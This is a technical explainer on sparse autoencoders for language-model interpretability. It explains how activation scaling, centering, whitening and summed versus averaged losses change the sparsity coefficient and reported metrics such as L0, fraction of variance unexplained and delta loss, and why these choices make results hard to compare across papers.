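# Activation normalization and the comparability of sparse autoencoder metrics

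## What a sparse autoencoder is and which numbers are reported about it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. They hope that each direction represents something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. They judge an SAE by how few directions it uses at a time and how closely the sum matches the original activation. The numbers reported for both depend on choices of scaling, averaging and baseline that papers have often left unstated.

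### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it computes a probability for every possible next token. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. At any site in the stack, each token has a fixed-length list of numbers called its activation vector, or activation.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the central vector of this kind is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector after ten layers is the starting vector plus the outputs of those ten layers. A layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream, on the output of either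 part, or on the neurons inside the MLP.

A single entry of an activation seldom has a clear meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the study from the AI company Anthropic that set the pattern for later SAEs, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many entries, and it gets away with this because only a few concepts are present at once. If that is right, a good description of an activation $x$ lists the directions present and their strengths:

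$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction, $z_i \geq 0$ is its strength on this token (zero for most $i$), and $b$ is a constant vector. The SAE learns the directions without labels. Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this direction was active. No single neuron in the model responded to Arabic script in the same way.

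### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ have $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $m$ hidden units, or latents, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. (Many papers call the latents features.) The encoder turns the activation into latent values:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder turns the latent values back into an activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

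The encoder first subtracts a learned constant $b_{\text{dec}}$. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ then measures how far the resulting vector points in one direction, the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts that measurement, and the ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The result is $z$, a list of $m$ numbers, most of which should be zero. The decoder multiplies each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by its latent value $z_i$, sums the results and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back. The SAE processes each activation separately, so its only information about neighbouring tokens is what the language model has already encoded in that activation.

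Some papers, including *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), leave out the subtraction in the encoder. The SAE can still express the same functions, because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb the constant.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average over a large set of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

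The first term, the squared error summed over the $n$ entries, penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term is the sum of the latent values multiplied by the L1 coefficient $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ pushes more latents to zero. Bricken and colleagues print the error as a sum over entries but note that they average it, while they sum the L1 term. With their 512 entries, averaging divides the error by 512, so a given $\lambda$ weighs the L1 term 512 times as heavily relative to the error as it would in the printed formula.

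A toy example shows why the L1 term favours few latents. It has $n = 2$, no biases, and three directions: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(3, 4)$ is the first direction at strength 3 plus the second at strength 4, or the third alone at strength 5. Both reconstructions have zero error, but the L1 total is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single latent, so the single latent gives a lower loss.

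The same term also makes activations too small. With $\lambda = 1$, lowering that latent from 5 to 4.5 reduces the loss further, because the error rises by only 0.25 while the penalty falls by 0.5. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls this shrinkage and gives the example of an activation of size 1 that comes out as 1/2. The reduction is $\lambda/2$ in both cases, which is a tenth of the larger activation and half of the smaller one. This suggests that the scale of the activations matters.

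Rescaling can also lower the L1 term without making the latents sparser. If every latent value shrinks tenfold and every decoder column grows tenfold, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls tenfold. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length one. A later alternative weights each latent value in the penalty by the length of its decoder column.

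### How each type sets sparsity

Four types of SAE recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they decide which latents stay active.

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the design just described, in which sparsity comes out of training as an indirect result of $\lambda$.
- **TopK**, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to language models at OpenAI, keeps the $k$ largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero, with no sparsity penalty at all.
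- **BatchTopK**, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, $k$ per token on average, and after training replaces this selection with a single fixed threshold.
- **JumpReLU**, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold below which its value becomes zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their total size.

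All four remain in use. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's release of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. Delisle and Tan (2026) trained mostly TopK SAEs for *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

Researchers set the number of active latents directly with TopK, as $k$, but with a penalty they have to try values of $\lambda$ until the count is close to the target. The values that work do not carry over between models. To match 16, 32 and 64 active latents with JumpReLU, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Readers can therefore infer very little about how sparse an SAE is from a coefficient quoted without its setting.

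### The three families of numbers

**L0** measures sparsity as the average number of latents active on a token, $\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_0$. A latent counts as active if its value is above zero, regardless of size. Bussmann and colleagues tested an SAE with 12,288 latents at an L0 of 32, which means that about 0.26% of the latents were active on average. The number can vary widely around that average. Their BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, and many of the tokens with the fewest active latents were the marker that opens each text.

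**Reconstruction error** measures how far $\hat{x}$ lies from $x$. The raw squared error comes in the units of the activations, which differ from model to model and from layer to layer, so papers usually divide it by something. A common ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Delisle and Tan define as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

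where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation over the training data. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that ignores its input and always outputs the mean scores 1 (when the training and test data have the same mean). Variance explained is one minus this figure. It is not the only measure in circulation: Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, also list plain mean squared error, cosine similarity and the ratio of the two vectors' lengths.

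**Effect on the model's loss** measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The loss here is the language model's cross-entropy loss, not the SAE's training loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 1/8 gives about 2.08.

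To measure this effect, researchers splice the SAE into the model. They run the model on ordinary text up to the chosen site, replace each activation $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The rise in cross-entropy compared with the untouched model is the delta loss, which Delisle and Tan call splice cost and others call delta LM loss or delta cross-entropy. A delta loss of 0.1 means that the geometric average of the probabilities assigned to the correct next tokens has fallen by about a tenth. Other papers report loss recovered, which compares the rise in loss with the rise caused by a much cruder intervention, such as replacing the activation with zeros. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% on that scale.

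Ranking SAEs by reconstruction error often gives the same order as ranking them by their effect on the model's loss. The rankings can differ because squared error counts a given deviation equally in every direction, while the model's later layers may be sensitive to some directions and barely affected by others. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels they tried, but it increased the model's loss less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest level, with 16 active latents.

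### Why a single point means little

There is a trade-off between sparsity and fidelity in an SAE, which can be adjusted through $\lambda$ or $k$. With no active latents, an SAE can only output its constant $b_{\text{dec}}$. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. A report of 85% variance explained is therefore uninformative without the L0, and even with both numbers, a reader can't conclude much.

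Suppose one method produces an SAE with an L0 of 40 and an FVU of 0.20, and a second method produces one with an L0 of 80 and an FVU of 0.15. The second SAE reconstructs better but is less sparse, so these two results don't show which method is better. If the first method reaches an FVU of 0.12 at an L0 of 80, it is the better method, at least at that sparsity.

This is why papers plot sparsity-fidelity curves. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed the number of latents at about 131,000, trained a series of SAEs of each type on Gemma 2 9B while varying $\lambda$ or $k$, and plotted each one's fidelity against its L0. Readers can then compare the methods' fidelity at equal sparsity, or the number of active latents each needs for equal fidelity. The main claim of the paper on Gated SAEs, a close relative of JumpReLU SAEs, is that they need half as many active latents for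 comparable fidelity. Plotting several points per method also makes the comparison less sensitive to a bad training run. Some curves in that paper bend the wrong way in places, which it attributes to difficulties in training.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of shared tests for SAEs, recommends training at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, with directly comparable baselines. Bussmann and colleagues complain that some evaluations in the JumpReLU paper compared SAEs with significantly different L0, because they used the SAEs closest to a desired sparsity.

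A comparison must also hold the number of latents fixed. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each, without explaining anything. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues treat a good curve as necessary but not sufficient. They found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, score slightly worse on the usual fidelity measures but are substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

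The curve still matters. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the SAEBench measures and found that none of them told SAEs apart as clearly and stably as plain mean squared error. When the SAEs were close variants of one design, only seven of 34 metrics separated them by more than chance, and four of those seven were the core reconstruction metrics. Reconstruction metrics are still the most sensitive measures available for small differences between SAEs, even if they don't measure quite what researchers want to know.

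The vertical axis of the curve, however, has no single agreed meaning. An author can truthfully report that the same SAE, on the same activations, explains 96% of the variance or 90%, depending on what the error is divided by. If one paper reports 96% and another reports 90% at equal L0, the first method seems to leave less than half as much variance unexplained, but the two SAEs may be equally good.

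## How activations are scaled and centered before training

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) presents more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and reports that raw activation norms vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites. (The norm of a vector, written $\|x\|$, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) A squared error of 5 may therefore be negligible at one site and as large as the activations at another. For this reason, most groups rescale activations before training, and many also subtract some kind of mean. They do both in several incompatible ways whose descriptions can sound almost identical.

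### One constant for the whole dataset

The simplest choice is to leave the activations unchanged. In their appendix on training, Bricken and colleagues describe how they sampled and shuffled the activations but mention no rescaling. They worked with one site in a one-layer model, so they had little need for settings that would also work at other sites.

Later groups mostly use dataset-wide scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same constant $s$. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from April of that year, the team chose the constant that makes the mean norm equal to the square root of the number of entries:

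$$s = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|}$$

A vector whose $n$ entries are all 1 or −1 has norm $\sqrt{n}$, so this rule gives the entries a typical size of about 1 regardless of the model's width. The stated goal was for a given L1 coefficient to mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) repeats the rule and the reason for JumpReLU SAEs and for crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that can read several layers at once.

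Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, give a different rule. They make the mean *squared* norm equal to the number of entries:

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}}$$

The May 2024 paper presents this as a brief overview of the April method and uses the L1 coefficient of 5 that the April notes recommend as a default. According to a footnote, the coefficient is only relevant in the context of the normalization. The footnote refers readers to the April notes for details, but those notes contain the other formula. Either the team changed the formula within a month or one of the two descriptions is imprecise.

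Lieberum and colleagues set the mean squared norm to 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}}$$

*Gemma Scope* scales activations so that the sparsity coefficient, and a second setting that controls how JumpReLU thresholds train, can be reused across layers and sites. The paper calls its rule similar in spirit to Anthropic's April rule, but it is closer to the one in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, differing only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in an activation. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, $n$ is 2,304, so the factor is 48, and a squared error in *Gemma Scope* units is 2,304 times smaller than the same error in *Scaling Monosemanticity* units.

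*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a suite of 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, almost certainly scales the activations for each SAE by a single constant, although its wording is ambiguous. The paper gives the factor as $\sqrt{D}/\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|$, where $D$ is the number of entries in $x$, which is Anthropic's April rule. After training, the researchers undo the scaling by adjusting the SAE's weights, which only works with a single constant. However, the paper also observes that the norm varies across positions and says that they "normalize the input x to have a 2-norm of √D", which sounds as if each activation gets its own factor.

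In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team released TopK SAEs for seven of its models. Their description of training includes an auxiliary loss against latents that never activate and a filter that drops activations with extremely large norms. It doesn't include a scaling or centering rule, so readers can't tell whether the team trained on raw activations.

### Mean norm and mean squared norm

The two Anthropic rules differ because squaring gives more weight to large values. If $r = \|x\|$ is the norm of an activation, then

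$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] = (\mathbb{E}[r])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The rules therefore agree only when every activation has the same norm. This is true of the inputs to some models in *Gemma Scope*. Lieberum and colleagues also trained transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. The model applies RMSNorm just before the MLP, giving every input vector the norm $\sqrt{n}$, so the mean norm and the root mean square norm are both $\sqrt{n}$.

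Moderate variation in the norms also makes little difference. If their standard deviation is a tenth of their mean, the two scale factors differ by half a percent. But a few very large activations can make the factors differ substantially. Suppose 99% of tokens have norm 1 and 1% have norm 100. The mean norm is $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1.99$. The mean squared norm is $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100.99$, and its square root is 10.05. The scale factors differ by a factor of about 5, and squared errors by a factor of about 25.

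The table shows how each rule affects the two kinds of token when $n = 2{,}304$. The last row is the per-token rule that OpenAI used.

| Rule | Used by | Norm 1 becomes | Norm 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling described | Bricken and colleagues | 1 | 100 |
| Mean norm $\sqrt{n}$ | Anthropic, He and colleagues | 24.1 | 2,412 |
| Mean squared norm $n$ | Templeton and colleagues | 4.78 | 478 |
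| Mean squared norm 1 | Lieberum and colleagues | 0.0995 | 9.95 |
| Each token to norm 1 | Gao and colleagues | 1 | 1 |

For a given SAE, the choice of dataset-wide rule changes raw errors and L1 totals but not ratios such as FVU, because the scaling constant cancels in a ratio. The choice also changes the effect of a given $\lambda$ in training.

The constant also depends on which tokens are averaged, so reproducing it requires the list of excluded tokens as well as the formula. Without the 1% of large tokens in this example, both means are 1 and the two Anthropic rules give the same constant. Lieberum and colleagues exclude padding and the markers that open and close a text, and He and colleagues exclude the same two markers. For SAEs on a chat version of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues also exclude the fixed prefix of the user's turn, because its tokens have much larger norms.

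### Normalizing each token separately

Gao and colleagues used per-token normalization, which gives each activation its own factor. They first subtract the mean of the vector's own entries, $m(x)$, from every entry, and then divide by the norm of the result:

$$x \mapsto \frac{x - m(x)\mathbf{1}}{\|x - m(x)\mathbf{1}\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The activations $(4, 2, 0, 2)$, $(400, 200, 0, 200)$ and $(14, 12, 10, 12)$ all become roughly $(0.71, 0, -0.71, 0)$, so the SAE receives the same input for all three. Gao and colleagues normalize activations this way before passing them to the SAE and computing reconstruction errors, so every token's activation has the same length when the error is measured. Under dataset-wide scaling, the same *relative* error contributes 10,000 times as much squared error on a norm-100 token as on a norm-1 token.

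There is a reasonable case for discarding this information, because GPT-2, one of the models they studied, does almost the same thing. Before each attention or MLP layer, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the layer never receives the vector's original size. But size still affects the model's computation, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalized residual stream, and an addition of a given length changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one.

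When researchers splice such an SAE into the model, the later layers need an activation of the original size. The researchers therefore have to keep $m(x)$ and the norm for each token, multiply the reconstruction by the norm and add $m(x)$ back. These two exact numbers per token reach the later layers without passing through any latent, and L0 doesn't count them.

### Folding a scale into the weights

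Most users would like to give an SAE raw activations and get raw activations back. With dataset-wide scaling, its developers can arrange this after training by changing a few parameters. Lieberum and colleagues print the algebra. Let $C = 1/s$ be the constant by which they divide, and let $\theta$ be the JumpReLU thresholds. During training the SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x/C - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = C\,(W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}})$$

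Afterwards they leave both weight matrices alone and replace the other parameters:

$$b'_{\text{enc}} = C\,b_{\text{enc}} - C\,W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = C\,b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta$$

The released SAE then works directly on raw activations:

$$z' = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta'}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b'_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b'_{\text{dec}}$$

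Folding works because multiplying JumpReLU's input and threshold by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. Take one latent whose encoder and decoder direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with an encoder bias of −0.1, a threshold of 0.2, no decoder bias and $C = 10$. Dividing by $C$ turns the activation $(3, 4)$ into $(0.3, 0.4)$, so the latent value is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ and the reconstruction is $10 \times 0.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2)$. After folding, the bias is −1 and the threshold is 2, so the latent value is $5 - 1 = 4$ and the reconstruction is again $(2.4, 3.2)$.

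Folding leaves the same latents active, so L0 does not change, but it multiplies their values by $C$, giving $z' = Cz$. He et al. fold their constant in the same way, then rescale each latent so that its decoder column has length one, which changes the latent values again. Saying that a latent "fires at 30" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of the parameters was used.

Folding can also lead users to subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ twice if they follow the training formula, because the second term of $b'_{\text{enc}}$ already accounts for that subtraction. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026), a study of interventions in Gemma 2 9B, guards against this mistake by stating that the decoder bias is not subtracted before encoding. When a suite's convention is unclear, a quick check is to run the SAE on ordinary text and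 compare the measured L0 with the published one. If a JumpReLU SAE requires activations divided by a large $C$ but receives raw ones, its thresholds are far too low and too many latents become active. The same check is worth doing with Gemma Scope 2, which may not follow the original Gemma Scope's convention.

Per-token normalization cannot be folded into the SAE's weights and biases. If we take the same latent without its threshold and ignore the subtraction of the mean, the activations $(3, 4)$ and $(30, 40)$ both normalize to $(0.6, 0.8)$ and give a latent value of $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. Multiplying by the original norms of 5 and 50 gives strengths of 4.5 and 45. A latent applied to the raw activations would compute $5 + b$ and $50 + b$, so matching those strengths would take a bias of −0.5 for the first activation and −5 for the second, and no fixed bias can do both. Subtracting each vector's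 own mean is less of a problem because it is a fixed linear operation that the encoder weights could absorb. Users of the SAEs from Gao and colleagues still have to normalize every activation first and undo the normalization afterwards.

### Which mean to subtract

"We subtract the mean" can refer to two different operations. In a dataset of two activations, $(5, 1)$ and $(7, 3)$, the mean vector is $(6, 2)$, and subtracting it gives $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$. This shifts all activations by the same amount, so it preserves every difference between them. The other operation subtracts from each activation the mean of its own entries. Those means are 3 and 5, and subtracting them gives $(2, -2)$ for both activations, so the difference between them is lost.

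Bricken and colleagues centered their activations by subtracting a learned bias, $b_{\text{dec}}$, from the SAE's input and adding it back to the output. They point out that this is equivalent to subtracting a fixed vector from all activations and then using an SAE whose only bias is in the encoder. They added the bias because, without it, the SAE failed to reproduce an expected pattern on toy problems with a built-in offset. They acknowledge that they support their design choices with intuition and anecdotes rather than rigorous ablations.

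They started this bias at the geometric median of the dataset, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. The geometric median is much less sensitive to outliers than the mean. If all the activations in the example with norms 1 and 100 pointed the same way, the mean vector would have length 1.99 and the geometric median would have length 1. Training can then move the bias anywhere that lowers the loss, so it may not end up at either point.

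By April 2024 Anthropic had removed the subtraction at the input and started both biases at zero. Lieberum and colleagues kept the subtraction during training but also started from zero. Because they scale before subtracting anything, their activations have a mean squared norm of 1 but usually not a variance of 1. For a dataset with mean vector $\mu$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2$$

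Suppose the mean activation $\mu$ has norm 3 and the variance around it is 1. The mean squared norm is then 10, and scaling it to 1 reduces the variance to 0.1. A squared error of 0.05 in the scaled units is 5% of the mean squared norm but half of the variance.

### Whitening

Some researchers go further and rescale each direction separately. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, subtract the dataset mean explicitly and then apply PCA whitening. They compute the covariance matrix of the centered activations and factor it as $\Sigma = E D E^\top$. The columns of $E$ are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, next most and so on, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variance along each. The whitened activation is

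$$x_{\text{white}} = D^{-1/2} E^\top (x - \mu)$$

They rotate the activation so that its entries are its coordinates along the principal components, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, adding a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. The result has variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. They estimate $\mu$, $E$ and $D$ once, from 20,480 activations for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Gemma 2 2B, and keep them fixed. They use a wrapper that whitens the SAE's input and reverses the whitening on its output, although the SAE's weights could absorb the whitening because it is the same linear map for every token.

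Their motivation comes from classical sparse coding, where whitening is standard. In their two-dimensional simulation with correlated data, the sparsest solutions recovered the true directions only after whitening. They then trained pairs of SAEs, one with whitening and one without, on one middle layer of each model and scored them with SAEBench. The listed settings give 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs and 8 pairs of TopK SAEs.

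| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Cross-entropy loss score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately a single latent classifies text in 35 yes-or-no tasks. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one class lowers classification accuracy for that class alone. The last row is a form of loss recovered.

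Sarawatula and Klindt emphasize a 372% gain in targeted probe perturbation for ReLU SAEs, but that gain starts from 0.021, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still score below ordinary TopK SAEs on both tests that delete latents. Whitening did not significantly change the TopK SAEs' scores on either test. The ReLU pairs are also matched by sparsity coefficient rather than L0, and because the penalty applies in the whitened space, the same coefficient may produce a different number of active latents. The TopK pairs have equal L0, so their gain of 0.055 in sparse probing is the most convincing result.

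Whitening worsens reconstruction more than their phrase "minor drops" suggests. For TopK SAEs, variance explained fell by about 5%, but the unexplained part rose from 0.163 to 0.206, an increase of about a quarter. The share of the loss that the SAE failed to recover rose from 0.010 to 0.032. They suggest this is because whitening gives equal importance to every direction, including some that may be mostly noise. That can only be part of the explanation, because they reverse the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, so errors along high-variance directions still add the most to it.

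An SAE's measured error also depends on whether it is computed in the original or the whitened space. Suppose activations vary along two directions, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and an SAE reconstructs the first perfectly but captures none of the variance along the second. Its FVU is $1/101$, or about 1%, in the original space and $1/2$, or 50%, in the whitened space. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on whitened activations from Gemma 2 2B and evaluates raw and whitened activations separately.

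## How input scale changes the sparsity penalty and the reported L0

Groups rescale activations mainly so that one sparsity coefficient will work at many sites. Without rescaling it usually won't, because doubling the activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the L1 term. The number of latents an SAE uses therefore depends on the scale of its input as well as on $\lambda$.

### The effective coefficient

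Suppose a researcher multiplies every activation by a positive constant $\alpha$. Any SAE for the raw data has a counterpart for the scaled data, with the same weight matrices and with both biases multiplied by $\alpha$. The counterpart's latents are $\alpha z$, its reconstruction is $\alpha\hat{x}$, and its loss is

$$\|\alpha x - \alpha\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha z\|_1 = \alpha^2\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\|z\|_1\Big)$$

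The factor $\alpha^2$ in front does not change which SAE has the lowest loss. Training on scaled data with $\lambda$ therefore has the same optimum as training on raw data with $\lambda/\alpha$.

In a model with $n = 768$, such as GPT-2 Small, normalization scales each layer's activations to a mean norm of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. If training then uses $\lambda = 5$, a layer with a raw mean norm of 10 has $\alpha = 2.77$ and an effective coefficient of about 1.8 on the raw data. A layer with a raw mean norm of 100 has $\alpha = 0.277$ and an effective coefficient of about 18.

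As in the earlier shrinkage example, the L1 term lowers a latent's value by $\lambda/2$, so the latent stays at zero when the matching component of the activation is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 5$ on raw data, this cutoff is 2.5, which is 25% of a typical activation's norm in the first layer but only 2.5% in the second. The second layer would therefore keep many more latents active, giving it a higher L0. With scaling, the cutoff is 9% of the mean norm in both layers.

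Differences of this size occur within real models. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026), a workshop paper on how token norms affect SAEs, reports typical residual stream norms of about 58 at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B and 407 at layer 27. Each activation has 4,096 entries, so under the same scaling rule, $\lambda = 5$ corresponds to a raw coefficient of about 4.5 at layer 9 and 32 at layer 27.

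The strength of the sparsity penalty also depends on whether the scale factor uses the mean norm or the mean squared norm. In the earlier example, where 1% of tokens had norm 100 and the rest had norm 1, the two Anthropic scale factors differed by a factor of about 5. A coefficient of 5 therefore gives a penalty about five times as strong, relative to the raw activations, under the mean squared rule as under the mean rule.

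JumpReLU SAEs are more sensitive to scale if their penalty counts active latents, as in Lieberum et al. Rescaling the activations by $\alpha$ multiplies the squared error by $\alpha^2$ but leaves that count unchanged, so a coefficient of $\lambda$ on the rescaled activations is equivalent to $\lambda/\alpha^2$ on the raw ones. If one layer's raw activations are ten times as large as another's, its raw coefficient has to be 100 times as large to keep the same tradeoff between error and sparsity.

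These equivalences hold for the optimum, but a finite training run may not reach it. Learning rates, initial thresholds and limits on gradient size are usually fixed numbers, which suit some input scales better than others. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on raw Gemma 2 2B activations were stable in shallow layers but increasingly unstable in deeper ones. Dividing by the global standard deviation restored stable training. At sites where that was not enough, the researchers divided each activation by its own root mean square instead, so a given $\lambda$ does not mean the same thing at every site, even within this study.

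### Sums, averages and other forms of the error

The formula for the loss can conceal another factor, as large as the number of entries, when authors print a summed error but average it in practice, as Bricken and colleagues did. The averaged form is

$$\frac{1}{n}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + n\lambda\|z\|_1\Big)$$

A coefficient of $\lambda$ with an averaged error is therefore equivalent to $n\lambda$ with a summed one. Using a coefficient from the 2023 experiments in the printed formula makes the penalty 512 times too weak.

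This explains some of the very different coefficients in circulation. The forum post *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* averages the error over the input dimension and uses coefficients of 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016. These look tiny beside the default of 5 in Anthropic's April 2024 notes. For an input with 512 entries, however, they correspond to 4.1, 6.1 and 8.2 with a summed error. (The activations may also have had a different scale, so this does not make the two sets of runs comparable.)

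The size of a coefficient can sometimes indicate whether the error is summed or averaged. The April notes print a summed error, and their default coefficient of 5 only makes sense with a sum. If the error were averaged over 768 entries, a coefficient of 5 would be equivalent to 3,840 with a summed error, and the cutoff for a single latent would be 1,920. That is about 69 times the length of a typical scaled activation, so practically every latent would stay off.

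Neither summing nor averaging the reconstruction error makes $\lambda$ fully independent of the model's width. With activations scaled to a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$, the single-latent cutoff as a share of that norm is $\lambda/(2\sqrt{n})$ for a summed error and $\lambda\sqrt{n}/2$ for an averaged one. Making the model four times as wide halves this share for a summed error and doubles it for an averaged one. With a summed error, Anthropic's scaling rule keeps the cutoff constant relative to the typical size of an activation entry. Whether this keeps the sparsity pressure the same depends on whether wider models combine more components per token, which the scaling rule doesn't determine.

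Some training code divides the squared error by the variance of the activations, and some uses the unsquared length of the error vector, $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2$. The table shows how each loss changes when the data are multiplied by $\alpha$. The last column gives the coefficient that would have the same effect on raw data with the same form of loss.

| Error term | Sparsity term | Error multiplied by | Sparsity term multiplied by | Equivalent raw coefficient |
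|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | L1 | $\alpha^2$ | $\alpha$ | $\lambda/\alpha$ |
| Squared error / variance | L1 | 1 | $\alpha$ | $\lambda\alpha$ |
| Square root of squared error | L1 | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ |
| Squared error | Number of active latents | $\alpha^2$ | 1 | $\lambda/\alpha^2$ |
| Squared error / variance | Number of active latents | 1 | 1 | $\lambda$ |

With an L1 penalty, dividing only the error by the variance reverses the scale problem, so larger activations lead to fewer active latents. The square-root error keeps the balance between error and penalty, but it also changes the training objective. Reducing an error from 10 to 9 lowers the loss as much as reducing one from 2 to 1, whereas with squared errors the first reduction lowers it more than six times as much. No constant factor converts a coefficient between the square-root and squared-error objectives.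 Variance division does keep the balance when the penalty counts active latents.

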